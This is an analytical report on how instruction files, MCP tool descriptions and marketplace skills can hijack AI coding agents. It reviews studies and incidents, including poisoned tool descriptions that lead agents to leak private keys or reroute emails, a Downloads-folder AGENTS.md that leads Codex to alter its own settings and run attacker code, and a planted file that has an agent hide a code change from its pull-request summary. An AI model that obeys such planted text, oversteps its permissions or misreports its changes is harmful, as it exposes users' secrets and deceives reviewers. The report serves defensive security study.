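A reviewer at Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring AI applications, noticed that a proposed change would let Claude use every form of cat, a command that displays files. The change's author may not have realised how broad this permission was. Claude might display the file where programmers often keep passwords, which would send its contents to the model.

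AI reviewers spend much of their effort on typos, broken links and mismatched version numbers. People most often point out what is missing, and they are far more likely than AI reviewers to call a line pointless or to doubt that a rule should exist. Neither group often raises security concerns.

The percentages show that AI reviewers did raise the concerns that depend on judgement, though rarely, so the researchers' description of them as "structurally blind" to these concerns is too strong. A project may also have set up its AI reviewer to look for bugs, in which case a lack of comments about necessity is weak evidence of what the model could do.

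In a second comparison, people caught at least one concern that an AI reviewer had missed in 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where both had commented on a file written with AI involvement. This comparison has a similar limit, because the study does not report how often the AI caught concerns that people missed. That figure may not be small, given how many typos and broken links the AI reviewers reported.

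### Testing AI reviewers on the same files

To find out what AI reviewers can do when asked for a review, the researchers gave three products the same pull requests and compared the results with what people had said.

The researchers started with 1,987 substantive comments by people, checked each one against the repository, the web and the author's response, and discarded 25 as mistaken. They could rebuild 446 of the pull requests as they stood at the time of review, and these contained 1,912 concerns. They tested Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Each product ran its built-in review command once per pull request, with access to the full repository before and after the change. The researchers turned off web access and trimmed the project's history so that no product could look up what happened next.

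Two people then judged whether each AI review had raised each concern that humans had raised. To count a match, a judge had to quote a passage from the AI review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The wording and the suggested fix could differ.

OpenCode recovered 75 of the 1,912 concerns (3.9%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and Codex 25 (1.3%). Together they recovered 132 (6.9%), and in 347 of the 446 pull requests none of them recovered any. Codex came last partly because it barely attempted the task, with 141 of its reviews shorter than 600 characters. OpenCode and Claude Code wrote full reviews that discussed the instructions but still recovered few of the concerns.

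The researchers explain these results by arguing that an AI reviewer can check a statement against the code but cannot judge whether a project needs a rule. The breakdown by concern only partly fits this explanation. In its favor, the products did worse on triviality than on stale content or on commands and links that would not work. The three products matched one of 146 concerns about triviality, whereas Claude Code and Codex each recovered 9 of 134 about commands and links, and the best result on stale content was 5 of 69.

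But the best result on spelling and formatting was 2 of 76, and spotting a typo doesn't require knowing a project's history. On overreach, the concern that depends most on judgement, OpenCode and Claude Code each recovered 5 of 98, about the same rate as for factual errors. No product recovered any of the 38 concerns about fabricated content, although a search of the repository should settle a case like PrivateBin's missing directory. Since recovery was low almost everywhere, a lack of judgement can't be the whole explanation. The AI reviewers and the people seem to have mostly chosen different things to mention.

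The scoring counts such a difference as a failure. An AI review that reports four real problems scores zero if the human reviewer wrote about a different one. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that the products fail to recover human judgement, not that their reviews are worthless. The test also has no human baseline. A second maintainer reviewing the same file independently would also miss some of the points the first one raised, and nobody has measured how many.

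Authors' responses to the reviews are better evidence that the misses mattered. Authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed (1,173 of the 1,653 with a known outcome), compared with 55% of the concerns that at least one product caught. The 71% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers had used an author's response as one sign that a concern was valid. But that affects both groups, and the products were still no more likely to catch the concerns that authors thought worth fixing.

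AI reviewers also sometimes endorsed errors. In Microsoft's Azure library for the Go language, a proposed file mentioned an old "services" directory that did not exist. A person objected, while OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's good points. The researchers' second example is less convincing. Codex and Claude Code both said that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, which the researchers describe as an invention because a person had confirmed Java 21. But Java 25 did become a long-term-support release in September 2025, so the models may have applied newer knowledge to an older pull request.

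AI reviewers do much better on ordinary code. The researchers cite a benchmark called c-CRAB, in which single tools recovered 20–32% of the problems and four tools together recovered 41.5%. On another, Code Review Bench, the strongest tool reached 73–77%. Each benchmark has its own rules for what counts as a match, and those rules matter a lot, since scores on the same kind of work range from 20% to 77%. Scoring differences alone are unlikely to explain the drop to 4% on instruction files, though, so these files are probably harder for the tools to review.

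It is unclear how much harder this is, particularly for newer models. The three models tested are older than those in the stale-file experiment, and nobody asked them specifically to look for stale, unnecessary or invented rules. A project whose only check on AGENTS.md is one of these review commands should still expect to miss most of what its maintainers would have said.

### A reviewer that follows the file it is reviewing

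An AI reviewer, unlike a person, may also load the file under review as its own instructions. Many review products are coding agents, which look for instruction files in the folder where they start. The researchers explain that current products open the proposed version of the repository, so if the pull request adds an AGENTS.md, the agent may load that file before it begins to review it.

If the new file requires agents to keep their reviews short and not to comment on documentation, a person would read those lines as proposals and could object to them. A reviewing agent may instead comply, and its short, approving review would look like a favourable opinion of the file. The researchers report that in several cases in their test, the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to audit. They give no rate, so it isn't clear how much this contributed to the low recovery figures.

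A hostile file can do more harm than a poor review. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, demonstrated an attack on agents asked to check an untrusted codebase for security problems. Material in the codebase let the attacker use the agent to run code against its user. An agent that reviews a stranger's pull request is in much the same position.

### Files that never pass through a pull request

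Somebody could have reviewed each of the changes discussed so far. But an instruction file can also reach an agent without a pull request, and attackers have begun to use such routes.

The simplest way to change an instruction file is a direct commit from an account with permission to change the repository. On June 3, 2026, the Miasma worm, a self-spreading piece of malware, reached five related repositories this way, including mantine-datatable, a component for displaying tables on websites. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a commit titled as a routine update of dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on. The commit instead added a 4.3 MB program and set up Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, the editor VS Code and the project's own test command to start it. Its title also included a label used to skip GitHub's automated checks.

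The worm relied on settings as well as on trust in the repository. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that these settings files can run commands automatically when a developer opens a folder or installs a project's dependencies, so the attack does not need a model to misread anything. The settings are in the same repositories as the instruction files, and a direct commit can change either without review. Two other firms, JFrog and StepSecurity, documented the worm's attack on npm, the public library of JavaScript packages, where it published 57 malicious packages. All three firms sell security products and have a commercial interest in the threat, although outsiders can check commits in a public repository.

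A dependency can also write the instruction file. NVIDIA demonstrated this with a compromised Go library that created an AGENTS.md when it detected that it was running in Codex's environment. The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the pull request's summary. A reviewer would never see these instructions and would have to find the delay by reading the code. OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, since a compromised dependency is already dangerous. That is a fair point about the damage an attacker can do, but a reviewer who trusts the summary could still miss the change.

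People also copy instruction files from one project to another. Google Cloud warns that this reuse creates a supply-chain risk, in which a problem in one file spreads to every project that copies it. There is no sign that the shared paragraphs in Zarzycki's census were malicious, but a review in the original project doesn't protect the next one if someone altered the text in between.

In October 2026, a malicious instruction file turned up outside any project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the user had started the agent. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and its report invites readers to book a demonstration.

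The file was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the malicious section near the end. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, notes that the length and dull tone helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install the package. No human read the file, and its length and tone would presumably have discouraged anyone from doing so.

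Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security suspects that a website put it there, since a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose the file's name. The company built a page that does this. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default, with a notification, while Brave asked first. The test shows that a website can deliver a file this way, but not that an attacker did so to this customer. The user would also still have to start an agent in the folder afterwards.

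Forever Security then tested the file on Codex. In more than 90% of attempts, the agent changed its own settings and ran what the file specified. Most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The company ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in unrelated projects would run the attacker's command too.

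The researchers had to write a different file for Claude Code. It contained instructions to change a setting so that the user's login token would be sent to a server the researchers controlled, and this worked about half the time. Claude Code normally needs a person's approval for such a change and often refuses to make it. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, adds that the researchers got code to run within the same session in about a fifth of attempts, and that no outside party has checked the company's figures.

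Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers are companies, and a company may be counted even if only one employee does this.

The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md in its working folder is doing what its makers intended. As a safeguard, Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there. Because trust applies to the folder rather than to individual files, Codex will also follow an AGENTS.md that arrives there later. Claude Code also looks for instruction files in the folders above the one where it starts, and since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. A file in Downloads can therefore also affect a project unpacked into its own subfolder there.

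## Tool descriptions supplied by outside servers

Users can open an instruction file on their own disk, but an outside tool's description comes from a server that somebody else may run, and the server's operator can change the description at any time. Such tools are heavily used. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the MCP standard, reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, although automated systems probably account for many of these.

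### From the server to the model

A user first connects a server, for example by adding its web address to the agent's settings. The agent software then sends the server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns an entry for each of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on July 28, 2026, defines the contents of an entry. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts. It may also have annotations, which label properties such as whether the tool only reads data.

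The software then puts this text into the model's context, either at the start or, as in the Claude Code session described earlier, when the model needs a tool. When the model requests a call, the user may see a dialog asking for approval, depending on the software and its settings.

The specification's example is a harmless weather tool. The table compares the tool's text with what Cursor, a coding agent, would have displayed in April 2025, judging by the approval dialog that the security company Invariant Labs recorded in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

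| Part of the tool | In the model's context | In the approval dialog |
|---|---|---|
| Name | get_weather | A simplified name |
| Description | Get current weather information for a location | Nothing |
| Input | location: City name or zip code | Nothing |
| Value for this call | New York | Hidden at first, and possibly incomplete when expanded |

The missing text does no harm for a weather tool, but the dialog would look the same if the description were three paragraphs longer.

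Cursor's dialog may have improved since then. The specification recommends that agent software make clear which tools the model can use, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and display a tool's inputs before sending them. A program could follow all of this advice without displaying a tool's description. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also locate the protocol's vulnerabilities particularly in the client, meaning the agent software.

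A server can change its tool descriptions between requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every tool list must now come with a suggested lifetime, during which the software can reuse its copy. The lifetime in the weather example is five minutes. After that, the software can request the list again and may receive different descriptions under the same tool names.

### Tool poisoning

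Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" on April 1, 2025, for prompt injection placed in a tool description. Its first demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. The description contained an accurate summary followed by instructions for the model to read two private files and put their contents in an extra input. One file held settings, which can include passwords for other services, and the other held a key for logging in to other computers. Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents to the server along with the numbers. The user had to approve the call, but the approval dialog did not show the key.

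In that demonstration the agent had to call the malicious tool, but a second one showed that a description can do harm even if the agent never calls its tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false technical rule that the email tool had to send every message to a certain address. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the agent sent it to that address, even if the user had named someone else. A log of this session could contain only calls to the trusted server.

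One tool's description can affect how a model uses another tool because the model receives the descriptions of all connected tools in one context. The protocol does not limit a description to statements about its own tool, and a model often has good reason to use one tool's description when deciding how to use another. For example, a calendar tool's description might sensibly include an instruction to look up a person's address in the contacts tool first.

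Some agent software asked the user to approve a server's tools at installation, but Invariant Labs also pointed out that the server could change the descriptions afterwards, which the company called a "rug pull". A server could supply harmless descriptions until it had many users and then add the hostile text.

Invariant Labs' two demonstrations used one product and attacks that the company wrote itself, so they show that tool poisoning is possible but not how often it works. The company also sold software to protect agents.

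### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured this for models available in August 2025. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote poisoned tools with help from language models. Each test combined an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool, placed in the model's context among the server's real tools. They report 1,348 tests, although their counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

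In one type of attack, the poisoned tool appears to do what the user wants, such as tell the time, but its description requires the model to read a private key first. In another, the tool is presented as a background security check and sets a rule for every file operation. The third type changes an input to a legitimate tool, such as the recipient of an email. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the server's real tools to carry out the malicious action, and the poisoned tool never ran.

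The success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings, with 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 59.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing an input worked best, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% for tools that imitated a useful function and 26.7% for false background checks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is hard for a model to detect because the user asked for the call itself. A user would also find it hard to detect in a dialog that doesn't display the inputs.

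Models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the hostile text. In another 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark counts as a failed attack because it isn't stealthy. The success rate therefore understates how often the descriptions influenced a model.

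The attacks' success depended heavily on their wording. Wang and colleagues found that an effective description specifies when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. They also tried hostile text from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts instructions in the results tools return. This text consisted of bare commands that didn't specify when to follow them. When they moved it into tool descriptions, it succeeded 0.1% of the time on the small model Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.8% for their own attacks.

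The most effective hostile text can be hard for reviewers to spot because it resembles a normal usage note, such as a rule to check permissions before editing a file. Obvious signs of an attack can reduce its effect. When Wang and colleagues added a tag marking the text as important, the success rate of changed inputs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%, although the tag slightly raised the average success rate across all models.

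Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is mixed. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3. But with reasoning on, the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion version was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

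All of these models are now out of date. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) gives a later figure from four models and defines success more strictly. An attack counted only if the record of tool calls connected the hostile text to actual harm in the test environment, such as a confidential email reaching an attacker. Poisoned descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs, compared with 38.7% for instructions hidden in images. The rate for poisoned descriptions is lower than in MCPTox, but this does not prove that models improved, because the attacks and the scoring also differed.

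### When the label decides the result

Scoring errors can also make an experiment exaggerate the danger. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, found such an error in their own earlier experiment, which tested four small open models with normal and poisoned tool descriptions. Their grading program could record a successful attack only if the test case was labelled "poisoned". If an agent used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the program could therefore score this as harmless in a normal case and as a successful attack in a poisoned one.

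In the original experiment, the program classed the results of 70 distinct requests as successful attacks or attempted hijackings. Ahmed and Abbas graded them again without the labels and found that 58 were authorised, harmless work. Only four security failures remained in the whole experiment. In three, an agent sent a protected note to an outside address, and in the fourth, an agent sent a message without permission. All four came from the same model and occurred with poisoned text, but they are too few to estimate an attack rate.

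The number of runs was also misleading. The experiment had 10,200 runs but only 180 distinct requests, and the models gave the same answer whenever they received the same input. The software had passed its tests, and anyone who repeated the experiment would have got the same wrong result.

Ahmed and Abbas propose that researchers keep the record of what the agent did, change only the label and run the grader again. If the result changes, the grader is partly measuring the label. The audit covers a single experiment, so it cannot show how common the error is elsewhere. MCPTox and *MCP Pitfall Lab* define success by the agent's actions, which should protect them from this error.

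### Looking for poisoned descriptions on real servers

The attack rates come from descriptions that researchers wrote. Two studies from 2026 looked for hostile descriptions on existing servers and got very different results.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official public MCP registry, a catalogue where developers list their servers. The registry had 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A search of the tool definitions in that code found no signs of poisoning, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide an action from the user or read a password file.

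Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027% of the servers could have contained poisoned tool descriptions. That limit is too low, because the program recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Applying the same formula to those repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%. The search also covered only overt attacks. It would probably have missed a description that redirects emails "for secure routing", like one in MCPTox. Kraishan checked the scanner's accuracy by hand for seven other kinds of weakness, but had no suspected poisonings to check.

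In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers running on the public internet in July 2026, using sources such as package libraries and internet scans, and ran a full set of security tests on 414 of them. The tests flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, a category that includes suspicious phrases in descriptions and unannounced changes to the tool list. Padilla does not report how often these flags were correct, and none of the three vulnerabilities described in detail is a poisoned description.

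The two studies examined different servers with different detectors, so the 47 alarms do not refute Kraishan's finding of zero. A running server can also send text not in its published code. Together, the studies suggest that crude poisoning is rare in the registry, but they provide no reliable estimate for running servers or for carefully worded attacks.

Padilla also examined the security of the servers themselves and found that 91.8% of the 414 tested did not use OAuth, a standard way to control who can access a service. Some of these used fixed passwords or keys instead, so not all were open to anyone. In one of Padilla's four searches, 106 of 464 servers let anyone use their tools without credentials. The 640 confirmed servers offered 687 tools for running system commands without a login.

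An attacker who uses these weaknesses to take over a server also controls the text, including tool descriptions, that it sends to every connected agent. The servers are also often short-lived. Of the 464 in Padilla's third search, 41.6% were gone three days later. Many were probably experiments, but a reviewer who checks such a server can't assume that the same server will be at that address next week.

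### How servers change after publication

Kraishan mainly studied drift, meaning how servers change from one published version to the next. The official registry records each published version of a server, and 8,900 servers had more than one between September 2025 and August 2026. Kraishan compared each version with the next, 37,160 pairs in all, and looked for changes in the server's description, the software packages it installs and the web addresses it uses.

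The study sorts these changes into three types. An additive change offers something new alongside the old, and a breaking change withdraws a package or an address. A silent change keeps every identifier but alters its meaning or destination, for example by rewriting the description or moving the server to a different host. Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had at least one change. Silent changes occurred in 40.6%, additive ones in 21.0% and breaking ones in 15.7%. The table breaks these down further, and one server can appear in several rows.

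| What changed | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| The server's description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Web address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Web address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Web address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Suggested program for running the package | 311 | 3.5% |
| Connection method | 84 | 0.9% |
| Library that hosts the package | 13 | 0.1% |

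The 40.6% figure measures change, not danger. Any rewritten description counts as silent drift, so a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new purpose. The percentages also exclude servers with only one version, which could not show drift. The 4,547 servers that changed make up about a fifth of the whole registry.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host are the closest match in the data to a rug pull. Someone who looks up such a server by its usual name now reaches a different computer, possibly under someone else's control. Kraishan does not claim that any move was malicious and expects most were routine, such as a switch to a new hosting company. A routine move and a takeover look the same in the registry data.

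Developers also have ordinary reasons to rewrite the text that models read. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wanted to change "just the descriptions, to improve the hook" so that ChatGPT would recognise the tools more easily. Such an edit is not malicious, although it may lead the model to choose that developer's tool over a competitor's. A hostile edit would reach the model through the same field, so somebody has to read the new text to tell the two apart.

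The census can't show how often tool descriptions change, because none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. Kraishan compared descriptions of whole servers, not of individual tools, and an operator can rewrite a tool description on a running server without publishing a new version. Padilla's tests came closer to detecting such changes by requesting a server's tool list twice, at least 30 seconds apart in some cases, and comparing the results. But they compared only the tools' names and schemas, so they could miss a change to the description alone, and they would also miss any change made a week later.

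Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan infers that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day, but this doesn't follow for a user who installs a server months after its release. Many developers probably correct their first version within hours of publishing it.

Drift may still be useful as a warning sign. Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a serious security weakness in their code. Kraishan thinks both may result from less careful development and does not claim that one causes the other. A server's popularity was a much weaker guide.

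### Who reviews the descriptions

A user who adds a server by its address bypasses every registry and directory. The agent software is then the only protection left, and the specification places few firm requirements on it. Software must treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), applied similar advice more broadly to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations".

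The rule makes most sense for annotations. A March article (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that annotations are hints, and that several of them help the software decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call. If a tool has no annotations, the software should treat the tool as able to change things. A dishonest server could label a destructive tool as read-only, but software that doesn't rely on the label can still ask the user.

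A description is harder to distrust in the same way. The model needs the text to determine what the tool does, so the software can't withhold it and still offer the tool. The software could show the text to the user, scan it or ask for approval again when its hash (a digital fingerprint) changes. Without such checks, a user who connects the server in effect accepts whatever it sends. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, likewise concludes that safe behaviour has to come from careful implementation, clearer specifications and better validation tools.

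The official Model Context Protocol registry mainly checks who is publishing. A developer must prove control of the name under which a server appears, for example through a GitHub account or a website's domain records. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company. The registry leaves security scans of the servers' code to other organisations, including the marketplaces that reuse its listings. It is still in preview, and *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes it as "quite permissive". Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. They could remove a server after someone reported a poisoned tool description, but they could not find one by reviewing registry entries, which don't include tool descriptions.

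OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT and Codex has stricter entry requirements. Its *Plugin guidelines* cover MCP servers and their tools as well as skills. According to *Submit plugins*, a developer uploads a package, fixes any problems that automated checks find and submits it for review before it can appear in the directory. OpenAI also scans the server's tools and requires the developer to explain why each annotation matches what the tool does. If an annotation is wrong, the developer must correct it on the server and rerun the scan.

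Later changes receive less scrutiny. After a plugin is published, OpenAI automatically picks up changes to its MCP server, including edits to tool descriptions, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. The developer doesn't have to submit them. A change to one of the plugin's skills still requires a new upload, even though skills and tool descriptions can direct the same model in the same session.

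The forum thread describes an apparently earlier arrangement in which OpenAI stored a copy of the tool list when the developer submitted it, so the descriptions could not change without a new submission. Calls still went to the developer's live server, so a tool could start behaving differently under its approved description. Automatic updates let developers correct an inaccurate description sooner, but they also rely on the automated checks to detect a hostile one. MCPTox showed that the most effective hostile text can look like an ordinary rule for using a tool.

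## Agent skills and the marketplaces that distribute them

A skill can do more than a tool description because it combines instructions for the model with programs that run on the user's computer. OpenAI's directory requires developers to upload a skill again after changing it, but people also install skills from marketplaces with looser rules, often without knowing the author.

### What a skill contains

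*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for reviewing code, which is a folder with three files. The first, SKILL.md, opens with the skill's name, a one-line description ("Analyze code for security issues") and phrases that should trigger it, such as "security audit". It then gives instructions to read all the source files, run a script called analyze.py on each one and write a report. The other two files are the script and some reference examples.

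The agent starts with only the skill's name and description. It loads the rest of this SKILL.md when a user asks for something like a security audit, and it runs the script only when it reaches that step. A skill can therefore be installed on a computer for weeks before any person or model reads its instructions.

To install a skill, the user copies its folder to a place where the agent looks for it. The skill can then use whatever access the agent already has. SKILL.md can include a list of tools. Pandey and colleagues explain that, in at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available, so it loosens control over the skill even though it looks like a set of permissions. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers they could parse, only 770 had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do.

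A skill's scripts and its prose need different checks. A scanner can search a script for known operations, such as reading a password file or sending data to an outside address. Prose has no fixed vocabulary, and its meaning depends on the situation. An instruction to copy every email to a certain address could be theft or a company's archiving policy, depending on who owns the address.

Attackers rely heavily on a skill's prose. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, labelled 632 problems in 157 malicious skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md, compared with 8.5% in program code. One publisher's near-identical skills account for 370 of the 632, so the exact split partly reflects that publisher's habits. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes a similar pattern in another marketplace, where malicious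 skills often contained no harmful code, only instructions to download and run a file from elsewhere.

Someone also has to compare the prose with the scripts. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three lines added to a SKILL.md file of more than 480 lines. The new lines direct the agent to run a backup script, which is normal for a skill, but the script uploads the user's files to an outside server. A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md would miss the upload, and the script alone doesn't show that the original skill had no backup step.

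### How the marketplaces grew

Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025. Two months later, Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 15,082 skills from skillsmp.com, one of the first marketplaces. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 73,193 from the same site in January 2026. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the site's size at more than 546,000 skills in March.

The site builds its catalogue by searching public GitHub repositories, so the total also rises when the search improves or somebody copies a repository. These figures therefore do not show that people wrote half a million skills in five months. Another marketplace, skills.rest, shrank from 27,365 to 25,187 skills between the same two crawls in December and January.

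In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) recorded the number of skills on three other marketplaces on March 9, 2026. Skills.sh had 86,800, SkillsDirectory 36,109 and ClawHub 18,412. They also searched GitHub directly and, after removing exact duplicates, were left with 238,180 distinct skills. By mid-2026, the security company ESET had analysed about 900,000 skills.

ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that became popular at the start of 2026. ClawHub stores the skills itself, whereas most other marketplaces mainly point to GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found at least one script in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 12–16% elsewhere.

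Attackers arrived within months. On February 2, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that it had detected hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills over the previous few days. OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal to scan ClawHub. Attacks on OpenClaw's users were still in the news in November, when Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) covered a report by the security company Acronis.

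Several marketplaces now run automatic checks. ClawHub combines VirusTotal with its own scanner, Skills.sh shows the results of three outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applies more than 50 fixed rules. Neither skillsmp.com nor skills.rest required any review when Liu, Chen and colleagues ran their crawl in January.

### From one skill in four to one in 600

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous differ by a factor of more than 100. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers count as a problem and how much evidence they require.

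| Study | Skills examined | What counts as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns, deliberate or careless | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | An automatic alarm for prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download | 13.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | A model's verdict of malicious or suspicious | 5.4% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | An automatic alarm that researchers then confirmed by reading the skill | 0.27% |
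| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour when the skill ran, confirmed by two researchers | 0.16% |

Liu, Wang and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" for three things that their software could not reliably tell apart: code meant to harm the user, such as a program that steals passwords; careless code, such as a skill that installs whatever version of an outside package is current; and access that could become dangerous, such as permission to read more files than the task needs. Their 26.1% figure therefore covers poor practice as well as attacks. Patterns that strongly suggested malice appeared in 5.2% of skills.

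The 13.4% comes from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report by the security company Snyk on skills that ClawHub had hosted up to February 3, 2026. Snyk flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, malicious code in 5.3% and prompt injection in 2.6%, so suspicious downloads probably account for much of the total. A download can be flagged just because it comes from an unfamiliar GitHub user. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but did not have time to check every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum.

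Another figure from the same report has been misdescribed as a count of attacks. The researchers found security issues in 1,467 skills, including minor ones such as clumsy handling of a password. The title of Snyk's own blog post about the work calls these "1467 Malicious Payloads", and Wang, Wang and colleagues repeat that description in their paper.

The figure of 157 comes from the strictest test. Liu, Chen and colleagues first searched 98,380 skills from skillsmp.com and skills.rest for suspicious patterns, using a language model to help check the prose, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did with files and the network. Of these, 762 showed some worrying behaviour. Two researchers examined the 762 separately and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably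 malicious. Most of the rejected skills were legitimate tools that handle passwords or test security.

The researchers describe their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. They rechecked a sample of 413 candidates that had not qualified, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds. If a tenth of such triggers were malicious, the total would more than triple. The marketplaces' maintainers removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. This supports the verdicts, although maintainers have little reason to defend a stranger's skill against a detailed accusation.

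Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to repeat the detection but could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and the published detection software flagged six of those. The original verdicts relied on people reading the evidence as well as on the software, so this result casts more doubt on the software as a scanner than on the verdicts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built a scanner and ran it on 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. It flagged 620. Two researchers read all of them, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 400 to be malicious, about 90% of them for stealing data. The marketplaces had not yet confirmed these verdicts when the paper came out. Nobody checked the skills that the scanner didn't flag, so 400 is a minimum.

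The share of malicious skills also varies by marketplace. ClawHub supplied 23% of the skills that Wang, Wang and colleagues collected, but 230 of the 400 malicious ones. The 157 malicious skills came from two marketplaces, neither of which is ClawHub, which may partly explain their lower share.

Of about 900,000 skills, ESET flagged around 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000, or roughly one in 300, as directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). The lowest estimates therefore range from one skill in 300 to one in 600, and the higher ones mostly measure suspicion or bad habits.

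Skills written without malice can still be risky. Pandey and colleagues found that seven out of ten skills had a capability such as running system commands, reading files or using the network. Of the skills with high or critical exposure, four out of five had a harmless verdict. If a well-meant skill reads public web pages and can run any command, an outsider could use a prompt injection on one of those pages to run commands of their own. The 5.4% of skills with a threat verdict include many tools that their developers openly publish as tools for attacking computer systems. These make up about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat. Whether a marketplace should carry them is a policy question that a scanner cannot settle.

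### Adding the repository as evidence

A scanner usually examines a skill by itself, although most skills belong to a larger project. An instruction to collect passwords looks alarming on its own but ordinary in a password manager's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how much this context changes scan results.

There was good reason to doubt the existing verdicts. Marketplace scanners classed 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub as malicious or suspicious, compared with 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. The scanners also rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of 27,111 skills on Skills.sh that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

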